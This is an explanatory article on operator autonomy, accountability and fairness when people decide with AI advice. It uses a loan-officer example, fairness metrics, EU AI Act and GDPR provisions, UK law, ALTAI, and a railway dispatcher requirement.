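# Autonomy, accountability and fairness in AI decision support for human operators

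## What autonomy, accountability and fairness mean when a person decides with AI advice

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to advise a person who then makes the decision. The advice may be a score, a ranking, a warning or a recommendation. Banks use these systems to assess credit applications, employers use them to sort candidates, courts use them to estimate the risk of reoffending, and hospitals use them to read scans. Grid controllers and train dispatchers use them to choose a response when something goes wrong. Legislators and ethics bodies tend to ask that the person deciding keep real control, that somebody answer for the result, and that the people affected be treated fairly.

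Suppose a loan officer at a bank has about ten minutes to decide whether to lend a self-employed courier 15,000 euros to replace a van. The officer's screen shows the application, a score of 0.31 (the estimated probability of default) and a recommendation to decline. Declining takes one click, while approving requires a written reason.

The loan officer is the operator, the person who receives the advice and makes or confirms the decision. The courier is the decision subject. The software company that developed the scoring model is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. A regulator, perhaps a financial supervisor or a data-protection authority, has the power to examine what the bank does. The decision about the courier's loan is a joint decision because the score and the officer produce it together. If the officer approves the loan despite the score, that is an override.

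### Autonomy: whose, and over what

Operator autonomy is the operator's actual ability to form a judgment and act on it, as distinct from a formal right to decide. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. An "approve" button can also be a pseudo-option if head office reverses every approval that goes against the AI's score.

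The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), lists the belief that operators always have authority to override among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. Even when the override control works, operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

*Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) lists four capacities involved in forming a judgment. The loan officer has to be able to express a decision (choice), know what the 0.31 measures (understanding), grasp what a refusal would mean for the courier (appreciation), and draw consistent conclusions from all this (reasoning). *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) instead distinguishes rational control from physical control over the system, and adds that people need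 time, knowledge, skills and accessible controls to intervene effectively. Ten minutes may be enough time to assess a van loan, but it would not be enough for a loan to a business with four subsidiaries.

The courier's autonomy is also at stake, but in a different way, because the courier cannot override anything. *Ethics in conversation* (2023), a study of a healthcare voice agent named Dora, describes human autonomy as people's capacity to control their own destiny to some degree and to act on their own reasons. It treats patients and frontline clinicians as separate groups whose autonomy the system might constrain. Its tests apply fairly well to lending: whether the system misleads people, whether they can give informed consent, and whether it works from facts they would consider relevant. A bank could fail the courier on all of these tests even if it gave its loan officers complete discretion.

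Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean an artificial agent's capacity to operate without human guidance, a sense that *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) notes but sets aside. "Degree of automation" is a less confusing name for it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers want AI to stop, uses two boundaries to divide it into levels. At the level of decision support, people both act and decide. At the next level, the AI acts but people still decide. Beyond that, the AI also decides.

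An operator can have little autonomy even when the AI system also has little, although *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an "area of conflict" between the autonomy of an AI application and that of its users and the people it affects. The loan officer's system has a low degree of automation because it only advises. If the officer has thirty seconds per case and a target for agreeing with the score, the officer has almost no autonomy, but the system's formal degree of automation is unchanged.

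### Accountability: answering to someone

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The definition goes back to *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the political scientist Bovens tried to stop the word from being used as a synonym for good governance. In Bovens's account, an actor must inform a forum about its conduct. The forum can ask questions, contest the answers and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

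Bovens insists that the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition of accountability, because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal sanctions, and the forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman with no power to fine anyone can still count. Publishing documents gives a forum material to work with, but it is not enough on its own because no particular forum has to examine them. Consultation is not enough either, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas accountability in this sense looks back at conduct. So a bank that publishes a description of its scoring model and surveys its customers about it is not yet accountable for refusing the courier.

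Applying this definition to a decision made with AI raises the question of who the actor is. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) names developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. One loan can involve several accountability relations. The officer answers to a credit manager for the individual decision, the bank answers to the regulator for its lending practice, and the provider answers to the bank for the model, if the contract says so. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that an accountability relation exists only when five elements are present: an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications for the actor. This is a useful check because organisations often name an actor and forget the forum. The scoring model itself is a poor candidate for the actor.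 Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same kind of definition to AI and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question it, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it.

Accountability also differs from two things that people often call "responsibility". Causal responsibility concerns who or what contributed to the outcome. Legal liability is an obligation under law to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Suppose a clerk at a credit bureau attached a stranger's unpaid debt to the courier's file, the score rose, and the officer declined. The clerk is causally responsible because the mistake led to the refusal. The officer is still accountable and has to explain why nobody queried an odd entry. The bank may be legally liable and have to pay if a court awards damages.

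*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, answerability (an obligation to give one's reasons) and blameworthiness. Someone who must answer can offer a justification, which denies that the conduct was faulty, or an excuse, which admits the fault but denies that blame follows. They can be blamed only if both fail. The loan officer might justify the refusal (the file did look bad) or excuse it (the screen hid the date of the debt). Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, as Sterz and colleagues summarise them, require a causal link to the event, sufficient knowledge of the situation and a certain degree of autonomy. An operator without real autonomy may therefore still owe an answer, but has a good excuse.

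### Fairness: three measures

Fairness here concerns differences in how the joint decision treats groups of decision subjects, such as women and men. It has several exact definitions, and they give different results. An invented set of 200 loan applicants, 100 each from groups A and B, shows this. In this example, $D=1$ means that the final decision is an approval, $G$ is the applicant's group, $Q$ is the qualifications that make applicants comparable, and $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay.

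Equal selection rates require the same share of approvals in each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

- Group A: 60 approvals from 100 applicants, a rate of 0.60.
- Group B: 42 approvals from 100 applicants, a rate of 0.42.

Dividing one rate by the other gives the selection-rate ratio, here 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Analysts often compare it with the US four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, stress that this is only a rule of thumb rooted in US practice and may not suit the EU. The rule comes from guidelines on hiring, so lenders who use it are applying it outside its original purpose. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding those guidelines, as the human-resources association SHRM reported in *EEOC Rescinds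 Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still face claims that a neutral-looking procedure disproportionately harms a protected group, as *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), in the Daily Report, noted while the rescission was pending.

Equal selection rates among comparable candidates require parity only between people with the same relevant qualifications. Kaya and Bogers call this conditional demographic parity:

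$$P(D=1 \mid G=A, Q) = P(D=1 \mid G=B, Q)$$

- Higher-income applicants: 45 approvals from 50 in group A and 18 from 20 in group B, a rate of 0.90 in both.
- Lower-income applicants: 15 approvals from 50 in group A and 24 from 80 in group B, a rate of 0.30 in both.

For the same 200 people, the bank misses the four-fifths mark by a wide margin yet treats comparable applicants exactly alike. Whether that comparison is reasonable depends on the choice of $Q$. It is reasonable if income is a sound guide to repayment. But if the bank demands far more income than the loan needs, and group B has less income, conditioning on income hides how the harm happens.

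Equal error rates require the bank to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

$$P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=0 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$
$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

- Group A: the bank refuses 6 of the 60 who would repay (10%) and approves 6 of the 40 who would default (15%).
- Group B: it refuses 7 of the 40 who would repay (17.5%) and approves 9 of the 60 who would default (15%).

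The bank makes wrongful approvals equally often in both groups, but it makes wrongful refusals more often in group B, and the courier would care about those. Wrongful refusals are hard to measure in real lending because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The three measures cannot in general all hold when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share who would repay (60% in group A, 40% in group B). Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $t$ the share of its good payers whom the bank approves and $f$ the share of its defaulters whom the bank approves. The selection rate is then $tp + f(1-p)$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by

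$$(t-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

which is zero only if the base rates match or if $t=f$, in which case approval has nothing to do with repayment. Suppose the bank corrects its errors in group B to match group A, with $t=0.90$ and $f=0.15$. Approvals in group B rise from 42 to 45 and the ratio reaches only 0.75. A perfect predictor would not help, since it would approve 60 people in one group and 40 in the other. Going the other way, if the bank approved 60 applicants in group B to match group A, at least 20 of those loans would go to people who default.

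Parity among comparable applicants can also conflict with other kinds of parity. If one group has fewer people in the higher income band, equal approval rates within each band produce unequal approval rates overall, as in the example of the 200 applicants. Error rates also tend to differ between the groups, because a larger share of that group's good payers are in the band where the bank approves few applicants. Better engineering cannot remove these conflicts, so someone has to choose which inequality matters most for the decision at hand.

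### Following advice, and approving versus watching

All of these measures apply to the joint decision, so they depend on what the officer does with the advice. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is following the system's advice when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite a description of it as using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Under-reliance, also called algorithm aversion, is rejecting the advice when it is right.

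The rate at which a person follows wrong advice should be calculated only from cases where the advice is wrong, and the rate at which they reject right advice only from cases where it is right. An overall agreement rate combines these cases. An officer who agrees with the system 95% of the time might be approving its advice with little scrutiny or, if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, catching every mistake.

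Selective following is harder to spot. The operator accepts advice that fits their existing views and rejects advice that does not. An officer who distrusts self-employed applicants might accept every "decline" for couriers and scrutinise every "approve". The average rates of over-reliance and under-reliance could both look modest even if nearly all the overrides concern one kind of applicant.

How much this matters depends on how people are involved. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor a system in use and correct, disregard or stop it. Kaya and Bogers, following earlier work, distinguish a human in the loop, who influences every decision cycle, from a human on the loop, who supervises and intervenes only when needed. People are out of the loop altogether in cases such as collision detection, where they may react too slowly to help. The loan officer is in the loop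 because no loan goes out until the officer clicks. If the bank let the system approve small loans by itself while the officer watched a dashboard and could halt it, the officer would be on the loop, and the system's decisions would take effect unless the officer intervened.

An officer who confirms 200 recommendations a day is formally in the loop but may contribute less than an alert supervisor. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process in effect becomes automated. It therefore wants deployers to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations.

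The three demands also conflict. The discretion that lets the loan officer overrule a bad score for the courier also lets the officer's own prejudices affect the decision. Restricting that discretion to keep decisions uniform can leave the officer accountable for a choice they didn't really make. And when only overrides require a written reason, having to justify them can push the officer to follow the recommendation instead of judging the case independently.

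## What the law requires of the system and its operator

Two European laws affect how a bank can use AI to support a loan officer's decisions. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight for certain AI systems. It treats the officer as a safeguard that the provider and the bank must make effective. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The officer's involvement can determine whether this restriction applies, so the bank has a reason to overstate that involvement.

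The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness, recruitment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. AI that forms part of a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I can also be high-risk, as software that reads medical scans often is. The term "operator" can mislead, because in the Act it means a business or body such as a provider or deployer. The loan officer is instead a natural person "to whom human oversight is assigned".

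### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Clicking through 200 recommendations a day is arguably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

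Paragraph 4 then sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The loan officer might need to know that the model learned mostly from salaried borrowers and is less reliable for couriers.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The clause singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, so it is aimed squarely at decision support.
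- (c) Interpret the output correctly. If the courier's 0.31 is a well-calibrated probability of default, about 69 in 100 applicants with that score would repay.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state. For a scoring tool this means little more than going back to the paper file. It is much harder for a grid controller, because the network keeps running after the advice ends.

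The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list. Clause (d) requires that an override exist, but not that overriding be as easy as accepting. The bank's screen, where declining takes one click and approving requires a written reason, could therefore satisfy clause (d) while encouraging the habit that clause (b) describes. A regulator could reply that such a screen fails paragraph 1's requirement of "effective" oversight, and the text supports either reading.

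Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 specifies a number of people. The paragraph does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, although seeing it would weaken the check. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

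### Article 26: what the deployer must add

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most for operator autonomy, because an override button is of little use to an officer who will be in trouble for pressing it. If head office reverses every approval that goes against the score, the officer has an override but arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The article does not mention time or caseload, although "support" could cover them.

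Other duties bear more on accountability:

- Deployers must monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.
- They must make sure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with their other regulatory records.
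- They must tell people, such as the courier, that a high-risk system is being used to help make a decision about them.

The logging duty covers only what the system generates automatically. A log could therefore contain the 0.31 and the recommendation but omit what the officer did next, leaving an investigator with no record of the joint decision. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, under a separate article.

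### When the rules start to apply

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, postponed the starting date of 2 August 2026 given in older guides. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

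| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even for older systems |

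Under the exemption for older systems, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A private bank could therefore license an old scoring product in 2029 and never come under Article 14. But lenders retrain credit models regularly, so they could lose the exemption if regulators treat retraining as a significant change in design.

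The AI Act already imposes one duty concerning operators' knowledge, but the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that they now only have to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Until December 2027, this is the closest the Act comes to requiring that the loan officer understand the score.

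### Article 86: an explanation for the person refused

*Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, gives the courier their own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

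This right applies even when a human is involved, so a refusal that the officer signs is covered if the bank based it on the score. An honest account of the system's role would have to include how much the officer relied on it. If the officer confirmed the recommendation without forming any view, the bank will struggle to name the main elements of the decision beyond the score.

Article 86 gives the courier a right to an explanation, but no right to have the decision reconsidered. The explanation can help hold the decision-maker accountable, but the article itself imposes no consequences for the decision. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge a decision effectively. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expresses doubt that the right will change much in practice, partly because it applies only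 where no other EU law provides the same right, and the GDPR includes a right to explanation.

The starting date of Article 86 is also unclear. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a bank that received a request for an explanation today could answer that its scoring system is not yet high-risk in law.

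### When a score already counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions that rest only on automated processing, which can include profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person express their view and contest the decision.

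For a long time, organisations could easily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person sign off on an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to the companies that did.

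The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection, because applicants could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank usually could not give one without knowing how the agency had calculated it. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

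So a human signature at the bank does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22. It is less certain how far this applies when the bank runs the scoring software itself, because the same organisation then controls the score and the model and employs the officer, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. "Draws strongly" is also a test of influence, so a bank whose officers examine every file and still agree with the score 95% of the time may draw on it as strongly as a bank whose officers never look at the files.

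The EDPS describes such a case in British policing, where Durham Constabulary introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS cites the concern that the tool was becoming the decision-maker, though the officers' frequent agreement with it is not enough to determine whether it was.

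### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

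EU law forbids significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applies. UK law now generally permits them if the organisation informs the person and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A UK bank could therefore refuse the courier entirely by machine and have to provide those safeguards, or it could involve an officer and, if that involvement counts as meaningful, have to provide none of them under these articles. The second option is better for the courier only if the officer actually contributes to the decision.

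Parliament did not define "meaningful", though ministers may make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not count. The same section has a separate test for the intelligence services, under which a process is not "entirely automated" if it includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. An opportunity nobody uses would seem to satisfy that wording. The test for banks and employers must require more, or Parliament would have had no reason to write two tests.

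The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. In one of its examples, calculating an insurance risk score is profiling, and setting the premium from that score without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reported on the ICO's recruitment work that many employers described their tools as decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in the outcome. The ICO (2026) also cites inconsistent practice on human involvement in its draft impact assessment for the guidance. A deployer's label for its system is therefore poor evidence of how people use it.

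### What the texts leave open

British law requires "meaningful" involvement, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. The EDPS defines the two words differently, in a document that expressly offers no legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves decisions and has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It is effective when the person's involvement tangibly improves outcomes, by preventing harm, promoting fairness or making decisions more reliable and accountable. Both definitions mention better decisions, but the first is mainly about the person's role and the second about results. For example, a loan officer who reads every file and freely overrides the system has a meaningful role, but the oversight is not effective in the EDPS's sense if those overrides mostly help applicants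 who resemble the officer.

Operator autonomy has no clear place in Article 14. The article's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it uses the word "autonomy" only once, to describe the system. The officer's freedom to disagree is a means to those ends. If a bank could show that tightly restricting its officers prevented more harm, the restriction would be consistent with that purpose, although clause (d) would still require that officers be able to override the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest a reading more favourable to autonomy. Article 14 addresses the risk of trusting the machine too much but not the risk of trusting it too little, which could reflect a choice to tolerate human error so long as power does not shift to the machine. They also warn that providers might encourage operators to overrule good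 advice, and that some of the resulting errors would harm the people the decisions are about.

Laux and Ruschemeier are mainly concerned with whether anyone can enforce the clause on automation bias, which they believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The duty falls on the provider, but the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. They therefore read Article 26 as extending the duty to deployers for the causes deployers control. They call this reading plausible, though the text does not spell it out.

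Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more to enable awareness of automation bias than put a warning in the manual, because Article 14 demands effective oversight and an untested warning may have no effect. Someone must then show when awareness has failed, which is difficult because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves bias. The officer who refused the courier may have deferred to the score, or may have read the file and reached the same wrong conclusion. Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments over many decisions, but re-enacting a bank's process for a court would be slow and expensive. The court would instead have to rely on expert testimony about working conditions, based for instance on time stamps that show how long officers spent on each case. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that future technical standards refer to current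 research on automation bias.

This argument is strong when applied to lawsuits over individual decisions, but weaker when applied to a regulator who can examine thousands of decisions or require a deployer to test its operators on cases where the advice is known to be wrong.

Their other difficulty is harder to get around, because proving that an operator wrongly followed the system requires knowing the right answer. They take an example from the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues, in which a recruitment system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The selection-rate ratio is 0.75, below the provider's own standard of 0.8. The employer may still reasonably judge the process fair, because the numbers are so small that inviting one more woman would bring the ratio to 1. The provider's standard also doesn't bind the person overseeing the system, who has to protect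 fundamental rights under EU non-discrimination law, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. Without agreement that the shortlist was unfair, nobody can show that the recruiter was biased in accepting it.

There is nonetheless a good case that oversight is meant to serve fairness. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, so it falls within the stated purpose of Article 14, and the EDPS includes fairness in its definition of effective oversight. But the Act does not specify how much unequal treatment is too much, and an operator is badly placed to notice it. The loan officer cannot see a difference in approval rates because it shows only across hundreds of applicants, and the officer sees one at a time. Awareness of automation bias does not prevent an officer from following the score for one group and overriding it for another. Ben Green, who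 studies algorithms and public policy, also objects that oversight mandates can legitimize flawed systems.

Somebody therefore has to examine the decisions in bulk, and may need to know applicants' ethnic origin or health to do so. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers may process such data on similar conditions, but the article expressly does not oblige them to check for bias. The bank, as deployer, is usually the only party that holds both the scores and its officers' final decisions, so under Article 4a the check on the joint decision is voluntary.

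## Turning general requirements into design and test criteria

Article 14 of the AI Act requires "effective" oversight, but engineers and testers need more specific criteria. Developing them usually takes six steps. A team starts with a principle, such as human agency and oversight. It asks a question about its own system, such as whether operators could come to rely on it too much, and turns the answer into a requirement. It then chooses a quantity to measure, sets a threshold, and names a person who must act if the system doesn't meet it.

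*Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter process based on work with six European AI applications. A team chooses the relevant principles, breaks each into components, devises practical measures for each component, and checks the result for gaps. For example, transparency includes traceability, which calls for logs, data labels and documentation. The check for gaps might then reveal that nobody has set up governance for buying the system. The practical measures are actions rather than quantities, and none of the four steps sets a threshold.

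### ALTAI's seven headings

A widely used source of questions is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018. Organisations use it voluntarily, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it is trustworthy. It has seven headings:

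| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and autonomy; human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security; general safety; accuracy; reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation |
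| Societal and environmental well-being | Environment; work and skills; society and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability; risk management |

Related concerns can fall under different headings. For example, over-reliance comes under the first heading, but the loss of skill that may follow from it comes under the sixth, which covers work and skills.

The questions on oversight cover whether the people overseeing the system have had specific training and whether they can safely abort an operation. ALTAI also describes a "human-in-command", who oversees the system's overall activity, including its social effects, and decides when to use it. At the bank, this would be a head of lending who can withdraw the scoring tool, since the loan officer can only overrule one score at a time.

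Many of ALTAI's questions begin "Did you put in place" or "Did you ensure", so a team can answer them properly only after doing most of the work. A yes can also mean very little, since a bank that showed its officers one slide about over-reliance could say it had a procedure to prevent it.

### Asking the questions before building the system

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic management that began in October 2023. Its partners include Swiss and German railway companies and several grid operators, according to the Zurich University of Applied Sciences project page, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*.

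Some of the project's researchers reworked ALTAI for the design stage. In *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems*, Fedorova, Stefani and colleagues (2025) argue that waiting to assess a system until development is complete risks missing problems that a team should have dealt with earlier. They used ALTAI to draw up requirements for an AI-assisted railway management system while it was still being designed. The functional requirements state what the system must do, and the non-functional ones state how well it must do it.

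ALTAI's question about a stop button shows how such a conversion could work. A functional requirement might be that a dispatcher can suspend the assistant's proposals with one action. A non-functional requirement might be that the ordinary traffic display returns within two seconds. An engineer can build both, and a tester with a stopwatch can check them. (The two seconds is an invented figure.)

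A design team cannot deal with all of ALTAI at once, so Fedorova and colleagues sort concerns into those within the current scope, those relevant at later stages and those that are not relevant. For a prototype assistant that runs only in a simulator, the sorting might look like this:

- Current scope: whether a proposal appears early enough for the dispatcher to consider an alternative, and whether the screen shows which trains the proposal would delay.
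- Later stages: whether dispatchers lose skills over years of use, and who examines the logs after an incident.
- Not relevant: whether users could become emotionally attached to the system, which is one of ALTAI's questions about human agency.

The resulting requirements depend on the system's technology readiness level, a nine-point scale from basic idea to system proven in operation. This makes early assessment manageable, but a team could also use the "later" group to put off awkward questions indefinitely. Skill loss, for example, takes years to appear, but to prevent it the railway has to plan training and rosters before the system goes live. Giving every postponed concern a readiness level at which the team must revisit it would help. Bayerl and colleagues similarly recommend labelling early answers "preliminary" or "forward-looking" and revisiting them once the system is fully in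 place. Concerns marked "not relevant" also need another look, for instance if the supplier adds a conversational interface.

The project combines this method with an approach to risk analysis from natural disaster management. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) divides risk reduction into reducing the hazard, limiting exposure and decreasing vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the rising water, exposure is the number of people and houses in its path, and vulnerability is how badly the water would harm them.

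For a dispatcher's assistant, the hazard might be a plan that sends trains over a track that closed an hour ago. Exposure would depend on how many dispatchers use the assistant and how many trains they control with it. Vulnerability would be higher if the dispatchers had not rescheduled trains without it for months. The supplier can reduce the hazard with fresher track data, and the railway can limit exposure by introducing the assistant at one control centre first. Regular practice without the assistant would make dispatchers less vulnerable.

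This division is useful because an accuracy figure measures only the hazard. A more accurate assistant produces fewer bad plans, but dispatchers may get less practice at spotting and replacing them, so the remaining bad plans could do more harm. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list over-reliance and deskilling among the risks their version of ALTAI should minimise.

### One requirement for a railway dispatcher

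*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the work that such an assistant would support. Dispatchers watch traffic around the clock. When a delay or a defect disrupts the timetable, they change a train's speed, path or platform, and in an emergency they may have to decide within minutes. A local change can affect traffic across the network, and helping one train run on time may delay another. In one arrangement that railways are investigating, an AI assistant helps dispatchers explore alternative plans or checks plans they have devised themselves.

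*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose authors include engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that strict standards have so far confined AI to railway applications that are not safety-critical. The example below therefore assumes that conventional signalling prevents collisions whatever the dispatcher chooses. The principle and the question come from ALTAI, and the idea of a last time to decide comes from Mussi and colleagues. The remaining steps, including their figures and job titles, are illustrative.

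1. Principle: AI systems should support human agency and human decision-making.
2. Question: could the system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance? In a control room it could do so by leaving too little time. If a plan appears thirty seconds before somebody must act, the dispatcher can do little except accept it.
3. Requirement: the assistant must show its plan early enough for the dispatcher to compare it with one alternative and carry out either.
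4. Measure: the number of minutes between the plan's appearance and the last time to decide.
5. Threshold: at least three minutes in 95% of the conflicts between trains that the assistant is designed to handle.
6. Responsible person: the supplier's lead engineer for the assistant's computing time, and the control-centre manager for the dispatchers' workload.

Mussi and colleagues use the last time to decide in their account of power grids, but the calculation works for trains too:

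$$\text{last time to decide} = \text{deadline} - \text{lead time}$$

Suppose two trains will need the same stretch of single track at 14:20, and rerouting one of them takes four minutes. The dispatcher must decide by 14:16. A plan that appears at 14:11 leaves five minutes to decide, which meets the threshold, while a plan that appears at 14:15 leaves only one minute.

The team needs to justify the three minutes. It could time dispatchers in a simulator as they compare two plans, and choose a figure that is long enough for nearly all of them rather than the average, since about half might need longer than that. The team also has to decide which conflicts the requirement covers. If a train breaks down two minutes before a junction, no assistant can give the dispatcher three minutes to think. The requirement should state what happens outside the system's "operational design domain", the engineering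 term for the conditions in which it is meant to work. For instance, the assistant might mark its plan as late.

This requirement also affects other requirements. If the assistant has to show plans sooner, it has less time to search for good ones and less recent information about where the trains are. A designer could meet the threshold by showing worse plans.

Step 6 names two people because either could cause a failure. The supplier might meet the threshold for every plan, but a dispatcher handling three conflicts at once would still have only about a minute for each. Naming these people makes them accountable in Bovens's sense only if they must answer to a forum, such as the railway's operations director, for missed thresholds.

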